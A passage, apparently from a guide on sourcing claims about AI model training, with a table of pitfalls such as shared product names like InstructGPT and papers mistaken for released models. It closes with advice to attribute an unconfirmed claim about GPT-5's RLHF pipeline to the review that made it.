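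| A shared product name | OpenAI called models with and without RLHF "InstructGPT"; DeepSeek used different rewards for R1 and R1-Zero | Search the developer's document for the exact name and version |
| A paper taken for a product | Readers assumed that text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT in the paper | Look for a statement, including in footnotes, that the released model is the one in the paper |

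The review *LLMs4All* also credits GPT-5 with "an expanded RLHF pipeline". This may be true, but it is unconfirmed because the review is a secondary source. Writers should attribute the claim to the review until someone finds an OpenAI document on GPT-5's training that supports it.
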